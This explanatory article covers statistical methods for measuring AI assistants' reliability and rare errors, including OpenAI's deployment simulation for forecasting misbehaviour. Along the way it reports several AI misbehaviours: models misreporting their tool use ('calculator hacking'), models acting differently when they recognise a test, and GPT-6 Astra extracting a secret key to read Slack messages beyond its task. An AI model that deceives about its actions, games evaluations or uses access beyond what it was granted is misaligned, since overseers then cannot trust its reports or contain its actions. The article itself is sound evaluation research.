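Two systems with the same 5% error rate can have very different values of pass^k. The table compares the assistant that fails half the time on 10% of prompts with one that fails 5% of the time on every prompt.

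| System | One pass | Five straight passes | Twenty straight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 10% of prompts | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors spread evenly | 95% | 77% | 36% |

These figures apply only to repeats of the same prompt. A user who asks five different, randomly chosen questions has a 77% chance of five good replies from either system.

GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 2%, so the model must have handled some tasks reliably. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. A stronger agent averaged 63.5% and solved 49.1% all five times.

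Newer models are still inconsistent on some tasks. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 26 of 48 tasks of one type at least once in three attempts, but only 15 all three times. On another type, GPT-6 Astra passed each task either all three times or never.

### Princeton's reliability study

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on an identifiable set of tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that developers can target the first agent's weaknesses but not the second's. The comment draws on a study of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, report a later version with 15 models. They use twelve metrics in four groups:

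| Group | Metrics | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4 | Whether five runs of a task had similar outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | 3 | How much accuracy fell after tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | 3 | Whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results |
| Safety | 2 | How often agents broke set rules, and how serious the violations were |

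Their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the invented case, the system with concentrated errors would score 0.90 and the one with evenly spread errors 0.81. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Estimating it from five runs per task overstates it slightly, giving about 0.92 and 0.85 on average for these two systems.

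Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a test of web research and other general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled faulty tools well, but many were sensitive to rewording. They left safety out of the combined score because an average could hide rare catastrophes.

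The finding of slow progress is informative, but it rests on only 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks, with one agent program for each benchmark. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.5, so the finding may not hold for GPT-6 Astra. The combined score also depends on the weights chosen for its parts.

### Comparing two versions

The company now wants to know whether a new version of the medicines assistant makes fewer errors than the old one. It runs both versions on the same 3,000 prompts, and pharmacists grade the replies without knowing which version produced them.

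| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 2,930 | 10 |
| **Old version wrong** | 25 | 35 |

The old version has 60 errors (2.0%) and the new one has 45 (1.5%). If the company treats these as results from two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.34 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 points worse to 1.2 points better, so the new version might be no improvement.

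A paired comparison uses the fact that both versions received the same prompts. Where both are right or both are wrong, the difference is zero, so only the other 35 prompts matter. If b is the number on which only the old version fails and c the number on which only the new one does, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 0.20 points, and the interval for the improvement runs from 0.1 to 0.9 points. The same replies now provide fairly good evidence that the new version is better. This calculation would not work with last month's logs from the old version and this month's from the new one, because they contain different messages.

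Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the benefit of pairing and averaging across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant if the comparison is unpaired and each model answers each problem once. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

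Wang found that repeated runs reduce uncertainty a lot, while Zhou and colleagues found that they reduce it only a little. The results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to a single model's score, where most of the noise comes from differences in difficulty between problems. Comparing two models on the same problems cancels much of that noise, leaving variation between runs as the larger part of what remains. Even with such paired comparisons and five runs per problem, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

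Miller also gives a formula for planning a comparison. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · Var(d) / δ²

questions, where d is the difference between the two scores on a question. Miller's example requires about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, but it contains a slip. With the variances and correlation that Miller assumes, Var(d) is 1/12 and not 1/9, so about 727 questions would be enough.

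For the medicines assistant, Var(d) is about 0.0116, so reliably detecting an improvement of half a percentage point would take roughly 3,700 prompts. Without pairing, the company would need about 10,800 prompts for each version. It should choose the number of prompts before testing begins, because recalculating the interval after every batch and stopping once it excludes zero produces false improvements. The same problem affects the monitoring of live data.

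## Estimating rare errors

The pharmacists found no level 3 errors, the kind that could cause lasting injury or death, in their first 1,000 replies. This is weak reassurance, because even a very rare error occurs often in a system that handles enough messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that at this scale users may encounter a one-in-a-million behaviour thousands of times a day. The pharmacists would have to read all of the medicines assistant's traffic to find the ten or so replies a week in which it recommends ten times the proper dose.

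### What a clean sample rules out

If errors occur at rate p and the replies are independent, the chance that n replies contain no error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

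Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the assistant's 10 million weekly replies, at two minutes of a pharmacist's time per reply.

| Replies checked, all clean | 95% upper limit | Errors a week still possible | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 333 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 | 3,333 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 | 100,000 |

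The Wilson interval for a sample of 100 with no failures ended at 3.7%, while the rule of three gives 3%. They differ mainly because the Wilson interval splits its 5% risk of error between its two ends, while the rule of three puts all of it at the upper end.

Researchers can also use the rule in reverse, to estimate how rare a failure a planned sample is likely to catch. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested OpenAI models on about 100,000 public chatbot conversations. They note that a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

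Both uses assume that replies are independent and grading is perfect. If the pharmacists miss a tenth of the errors, the limit rises to 3 / (0.9n).

A sample large enough to catch a rare error may still be too small to measure its rate. Suppose level 3 errors of all kinds occur in one reply in 10,000, or 1,000 times a week. A random sample of 10,000 replies would have a 37% chance of containing none, a 37% chance of containing exactly one and a 26% chance of containing two or more. The company could therefore easily estimate zero, 1,000 or 2,000 errors a week, even if the assistant hadn't changed.

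### More false alarms than errors

A model grader can read far more replies than the pharmacists can. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.999, which is much better than the grader in the earlier example, and it reads a million replies. About 100 of them contain a level 3 error, and it flags 90 of those. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900, so only 8% of its flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 0.9999.

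Correcting for the grader's mistakes helps little here. The grader flags 0.109% of replies, and false alarms account for 0.100 percentage points of that. Overestimating the false-alarm rate by 0.01 percentage points would therefore make the corrected error rate negative. Dividing the flagged rate by the sensitivity gives a safe upper bound of about 0.12%, but that is twelve times the true rate.

False alarms also distort Pinterest's estimates of how often people view content that breaks its rules, because such views are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content views involve a violation, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Missed violations distort the estimate much less, so Pinterest writes its grader's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. It also treats any sudden rise in the estimate as suspect until it has relabelled the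 same items and experts have checked the ones that affect the estimate most.

OpenAI describes a similar trade-off in measuring sensitive ChatGPT conversations. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe ones. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In October 2025, besides its figures for psychosis and mania, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and that 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These are rates of risky situations rather than errors, but false positives affect estimates of rare errors in the same way.

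OpenAI warns that small differences in method can significantly change such figures, and that its own estimates may change materially. A detector with a specificity of 0.9999 would wrongly flag about 0.01% of messages, which is as large as OpenAI's entire estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The announcement does not give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell how much false alarms affect the published rates.

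### Sorting the replies and sampling both groups

The company can avoid the false alarms by using the model only to sort replies and letting people decide which are errors. In this method, called two-stage sampling, an inexpensive classifier first divides all the week's replies into flagged and unflagged groups. The pharmacists then check a random sample from each group, and the company multiplies each group's error rate by the group's size, as it did for dosage questions. The table shows what would happen if the classifier were as accurate as the grader above and the pharmacists had time to check 10,000 replies.

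| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the week | 10,900 | 9,989,100 |
| Level 3 errors among them | 900 | 100 |
| Replies checked | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors expected in the sample | 83 | 0.09 |
| Replies that each checked reply represents | 11 | 1,110 |
| Standard error of the estimated number of errors | 95 | 333 |

The combined standard error is about 350 errors a week, compared with 1,000 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need more than 80,000 replies to match it.

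The 100 errors that the classifier missed account for 93% of the remaining variance, even though the pharmacists spend 90% of their time on the unflagged group. If they read every flagged reply, the combined standard error would fall only from about 350 to 333. They have a 91% chance of finding no errors among the 9,000 unflagged replies, in which case the company would estimate about 900 errors a week. By the rule of three, though, the unflagged group could still contain as many as 3,330 more. If the pharmacists found one error there, the estimate would more than double, to about 2,000.

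*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes a similar design for estimating what share of violations a platform catches, and advises that groups with very few violations need few labels. That advice is reasonable for groups of similar size, but here the unflagged group is more than 900 times as large as the flagged one, so a tiny mistake in estimating its error rate changes the estimated total by hundreds of errors. Neyman allocation would assign about 91% of the labels to the unflagged group.

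High accuracy can also mislead a company deciding where to use its reviewers. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews in groups where a model's ratings predict human ratings well. The classifier is correct on 99.999% of the unflagged replies, but it gives them all the same verdict, so the pharmacists can't use its verdicts to find the 100 errors among them. A classifier that gives each reply a risk score is more useful, because the pharmacists can then check more of the replies it almost flagged.

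### Importance sampling

Pinterest gives riskier items a higher chance of selection and then weights the results, which is a form of importance sampling. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how variants of this method help to estimate the share of YouTube videos that break each of the site's policies.

Researchers can apply the same idea to the outputs that a model might produce for a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw outputs from a stand-in, a version of the model altered to fail more often. They then weight each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

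p = (1/k) · Σ_i h(x_i) · P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

Here k is the number of outputs, h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities that the original and the stand-in give to output x_i.

Suppose a prompt leads the medicines assistant to recommend a tenfold dose once in 10,000 attempts, while the stand-in does so half the time. If each bad reply is 5,000 times as likely from the stand-in, it counts as 1/5,000 of an error. The stand-in's 500 replies contain about 250 errors, which together count as 0.05 of an error. Dividing that by 500 gives an estimated error rate of one in 10,000. If the company had drawn 500 replies from the assistant itself, it would have had about a 95% chance of finding no errors.

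Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each by greedy decoding. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the estimates from those 10,000 samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison is rough at such low rates because 10,000 ordinary samples would contain only about one harmful answer.

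Innocent rewording changed some of the probabilities by several orders of magnitude, so the company can't assume a prompt is safe just because the assistant handled a similar one well.

The method requires access to the model's weights. The stand-in must also be able to fail in every way the original does. If it almost never produces one of the original's types of failure, most samples will miss that type and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues tested single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering, so the method may need changes for newer systems.

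Liu and colleagues start many replies from the original model instead of a stand-in. At intervals, they pause and use signals from inside the model to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy replies from the riskier groups and drop some from the others, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if they replace a partial reply of weight 1/100 with four copies, each copy has a weight of 1/400. The estimate is unbiased however they group the replies, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. They can also reuse the same replies if they later change the definition of a failure.

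Estimates of very low probabilities can be too high or too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods on small models for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned zero, while an established method based on the models' internal activity tended to overestimate. The paper's own method often did best when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the established method could do better when underestimates were penalised heavily. The medicines company should probably prefer an overestimate of how often users receive a tenfold dose, but it needs to make that choice before it sees the results.

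### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone prompts

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on prompts that the company already has. Next week's 10 million messages may include a prompt that is more likely to make the model fail than any of these. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), an Anthropic-led study, uses the worst prompts in a much smaller set to forecast how likely the model is to fail on the worst of the 10 million.

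They begin with the probability p that the model fails on each prompt, which can be above zero even if no sampled output has failed. They convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a higher score, extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

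ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

On this line, making the prompt ten times as rare always divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts. The worst 1% of them each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a tenfold dose, and the single worst has a one-in-10,000 chance. Between those two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Continuing the line gives these forecasts:

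| Rarity of the prompt | Chance of failure on it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 16% | Forecast |

The company should therefore expect a week of 10 million messages to include a prompt on which the assistant fails about one time in six, even though the worst prompt in its tests caused a failure only once in 10,000 attempts.

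In their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of the forecasts must have been much further off.

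Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because the researchers could save computing time by calculating it directly from the token probabilities. A smaller test counted any sampled answer that contained a key term. In three-quarters of cases in that test, the method correctly forecast whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not study the effect of users changing their behaviour.

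Two later studies tested the approach with different results. Angell and colleagues replaced the single specific answer with their importance-sampling estimates and accurately forecast the worst-case risk on unseen prompts. But their prompts were 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, and they used a random 30% to predict the other 70%, so most of the unseen prompts were rewordings of requests they had already measured.

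Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word, using real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They tested eleven models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all of them. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

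Jones and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions: that the highest scores continue to follow a straight line beyond the tested range, and that the test set includes any rare kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. The second assumption seems particularly doubtful for ordinary traffic, because users ask for many different things, whereas the researchers generated all the requests about a substance from the same instruction. If one message in 100,000 to the medicines assistant comes from a parent converting a premature baby's dose from millilitres to drops, a test set of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly contain no such message. The line then describes only the other messages, and fitting it differently would not fix that.

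Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the WildChat prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 in a small model and barely changed its other behaviour. They caution that a model trained this way may learn to score well on the risk measure without becoming safer. The medicines company could reasonably look for dangerous prompts when the forecast is high, but the WildChat results suggest that it should not treat a low forecast as proof of safety.

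### When to report only an upper limit

A sample with no errors gives an upper limit and nothing else. With a few errors, the company can calculate a rate, but the range around it is very wide. These are 95% ranges for the assistant's weekly total after a random check of 10,000 replies:

| Errors found | Estimated errors a week | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | Up to 3,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 to 5,600 |
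| 3 | 3,000 | 620 to 8,800 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,800 to 18,400 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 20,200 to 42,800 |

With fewer than about ten errors, the upper limit of the range is more than four times the lower limit, and is usually the more useful number. Williams and colleagues face the same constraint before a release, when they can detect new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above about 0.003%. They suggest that stratified sampling could find rarer failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

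Meta's *Prevalence* explains that when reviewers find too few violations of some type on Facebook or Instagram to estimate a rate precisely, the company publishes only a 95% upper limit, such as "no more than 4 views in 10,000". Meta warns that a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point in such a limit may not reflect a real change in the content. The limit also depends on how many items the reviewers check. If the medicines company halved a sample that contained no errors, its upper limit would double even though the assistant had not changed.

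The company can combine an upper limit with a count of confirmed cases. Reading all 10,900 flagged replies would take about 360 hours and confirm 900 level 3 errors, the minimum for the week. If a sample of 9,000 unflagged replies contained none, the 95% upper limit on missed errors would be 3,330, for a total between 900 and about 4,200. For tenfold doses alone, the same work would confirm about nine cases, and the upper limit on missed ones would still be 3,330.

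## Forecasting error rates before release

So far, the medicines company has estimated how often users receive errors by sampling replies the assistant had already sent. It can't do that for a new version that no user has tried, but it can give the new version users' messages from last month's conversations with the old version to answer. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for doing this, called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tested the method on four successive releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

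### Replaying old conversations

Suppose a user asked the old version of a medicines assistant whether she could take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and then followed up with "What if I only take it at night?" If the random draw picks her second message, the software keeps the conversation through that message, including the old version's first answer, and deletes the rest. The new version then writes the next reply.

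An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet. The team adds any new kinds to its list, writes grading instructions for every kind, and freezes those instructions. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that kind of failure. If the company releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations and compares the actual rate with the forecast. The instructions stay frozen because a change in grading could otherwise be mistaken for a forecasting error.

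Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the error rate when a new model X answers messages from conversations with an old model Y, and r(X) for the rate after X's release. The forecast is that

r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

This method compares single replies, so it leaves out anything that develops over several turns. If the new model tends to ask for the user's age first, the simulation contains the question but not the advice that would follow it. The new model also inherits the old model's mistakes, because the old model's earlier replies stay in the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

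### How the forecasts turned out

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They used each model's conversations to forecast the behaviour of its successor. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool.

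The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions publicly on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they were not finished before the release. These are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

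| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search, would almost disappear. Instead, the rate of calculator hacking more than tripled and was 21 times the forecast, the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

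The simulation was better than OpenAI's challenging prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the prompts. Both missed a rise in sexual content from 53.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 to 88.7 for GPT-5.2.

In the 13 cases with larger changes, the simulation was right 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. The difference comes from five cases that only the simulation got right. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five about one time in 16. Three of the five concern extremism, for which the challenging prompts could not predict a change. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7, which favours the simulation slightly. In the 14 cases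 with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times. Some of those changes were too small to predict, such as a fall in unsafe self-harm replies from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000.

Across the 60 forecasts for the three releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The correlation between forecasts and production rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because fabricated facts are about 70 times as common as extremism and any sensible forecast would put them in the right order.

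### The assumption that nothing changes

A company can forecast without a simulation by assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the median error of this assumption was also a factor of about 1.5. Its worst error was a factor of about 5, compared with 21 for the simulation.

The researchers had registered a test of whether the simulation would beat this assumption. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the production result, using

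−[r · ln p + (1 − r) · ln(1 − p)]

where r is the rate in production and a lower score is better. They averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Then they worked out how often an average at least as favourable to the simulation would arise if the sign of each difference were random. The answer was 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the test gave no support to the claim that simulation is better overall.

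This score gives most weight to common failures. For rare events, the penalty for an imperfect forecast is close to r · ln(r/p) − r + p. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, which added a penalty of about 105 per 100,000. The 21-fold miss on calculator hacking added only 73, and a 3.5-fold miss on extremism added 2.5. The overall result therefore depends mostly on three of the 20 categories. The simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and better by a similar margin on lying about tools.

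The result was also sensitive to a clerical error. The April registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Before the team corrected the inputs, p was 0.20.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. It was more accurate than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison somewhat favors the simulation, because it picks out the categories where the assumption of no change was wrong by at least that much, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. Still, a company loses little if it forecasts 11 errors when there will be 12, and it could lose a lot by missing a threefold rise.

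Forecasting production rates from challenging prompts worked less well. For each kind of disallowed content, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their production rates, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses to the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the results and do not treat it as confirmation.

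A company should probably start from the old version's error rates and use the simulation to look for large changes. It should investigate those changes before release, even though some will be artefacts of the simulation.

### Looking for failures that nobody listed

A simulation can also reveal kinds of failure the team had not thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before that release. It was the only significant new form of misaligned behaviour OpenAI identified in ChatGPT over the period. This is limited evidence because it is a single success, identified in retrospect, and especially because the behaviour was fairly common.

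For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of about 700,000 production conversations found none. A behaviour that common should appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The team assumed that its audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times. If the audit can miss such a behaviour, its result is weaker evidence for the prediction.

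### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the ones that users will have with the new model, or because the simulated system differs from the released one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by running it on its own production conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. The total error is the product of two ratios:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

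In the first ratio on the right, the model and the simulated system stay the same and only the conversations change. In the second, the model answers conversations from its own release, so any difference from production comes from the simulation or chance. The two errors can partly or fully cancel. If old conversations make a forecast 1.5 times too high and the simulated system makes it 1.5 times too low, the forecast will be correct by luck.

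For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulated system, including most of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. A perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software generating the simulated replies worked differently from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it. This is encouraging because engineers can fix this kind of error, unlike errors caused by changes in what users ask.

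Using more recent conversations should reduce the other error. The researchers drew theirs from a long period of past traffic, but misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's use than between models. The low figure of 2.5 comes from a series of fairly similar models. A release that lets people do something new, such as connecting the chatbot to their email, could change the conversations much more.

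### Why tools are hard to simulate

When a model only writes text, the old conversation contains nearly everything it needs to respond. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs or send network requests. Each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment, and some calls change that state. By the time of the simulation, somebody may have deleted a file or repaired a broken server.

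Connecting the new model to live systems would not solve this and could cause the harm the company wants to forecast. If a later version of the medicines assistant could order repeat prescriptions, replaying last month's conversations while it was connected to the real ordering system would send people tablets they didn't need.

OpenAI instead has a second language model simulate the results of the tool calls. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the second model the record of the original task so that it could return the original result when the new agent repeated a call. The second model could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the task, and it had a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some network services.

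Another model judged how realistic the results were. It saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in real use. Comparing these rates is more useful for checking a forecast, since a judge might overlook a difference that changes how an agent behaves. All the tasks came from the subset for which OpenAI had the complete code, so agents that depend more on outside services may be harder to simulate.

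### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that somebody is testing it. Let w be the share of conversations that it takes for tests, e_t its error rate in those, and e_r its error rate in the others. The measured rate is then

w · e_t + (1 − w) · e_r

Suppose the medicines assistant makes errors in 2% of replies when it treats the user as real, but only 0.5% when it treats the conversation as a possible test and responds more carefully. An exam that it always recognises would give an error rate of 0.5%. If it treats 5% of ordinary conversations as possible tests, users encounter an error rate of about 1.9%. A simulation would give the same rate if the assistant treated 5% of the simulated conversations as possible tests, so they don't all have to pass as real.

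Recognizing a test can also raise a model's measured error rate. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment where nothing matters.

Williams and colleagues tested how recognisable different evaluations are by giving GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own conversations and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They separately searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for reasoning about how people might grade or monitor it.

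| Source of conversations | Labelled as an evaluation | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

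Two private OpenAI tests gave similar results in the first column, 98.9% and 99.5%. The detector seemed to rely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the chatbot or wanting help with schoolwork.

The first column shows whether GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, which doesn't mean that it considered this while answering. It labelled nearly all the AIME problems as tests but rarely mentioned grading when solving them, and knowing that a mathematics problem comes from an exam probably changes the answer very little. Recognition matters more in tests of whether a model will deceive or break rules, where good behaviour might depend on the model believing it is being watched. In those tests, the monitors also more often judged that the reasoning had influenced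 what the model did.

### GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks

OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This produced the severity ratings for GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redid the same tasks, so the two models can be compared.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
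| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer serious flags. In one flagged case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. Neither model received a flag at level 4. However, GPT-6 Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

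Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 70%. Both models also had the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the gap.

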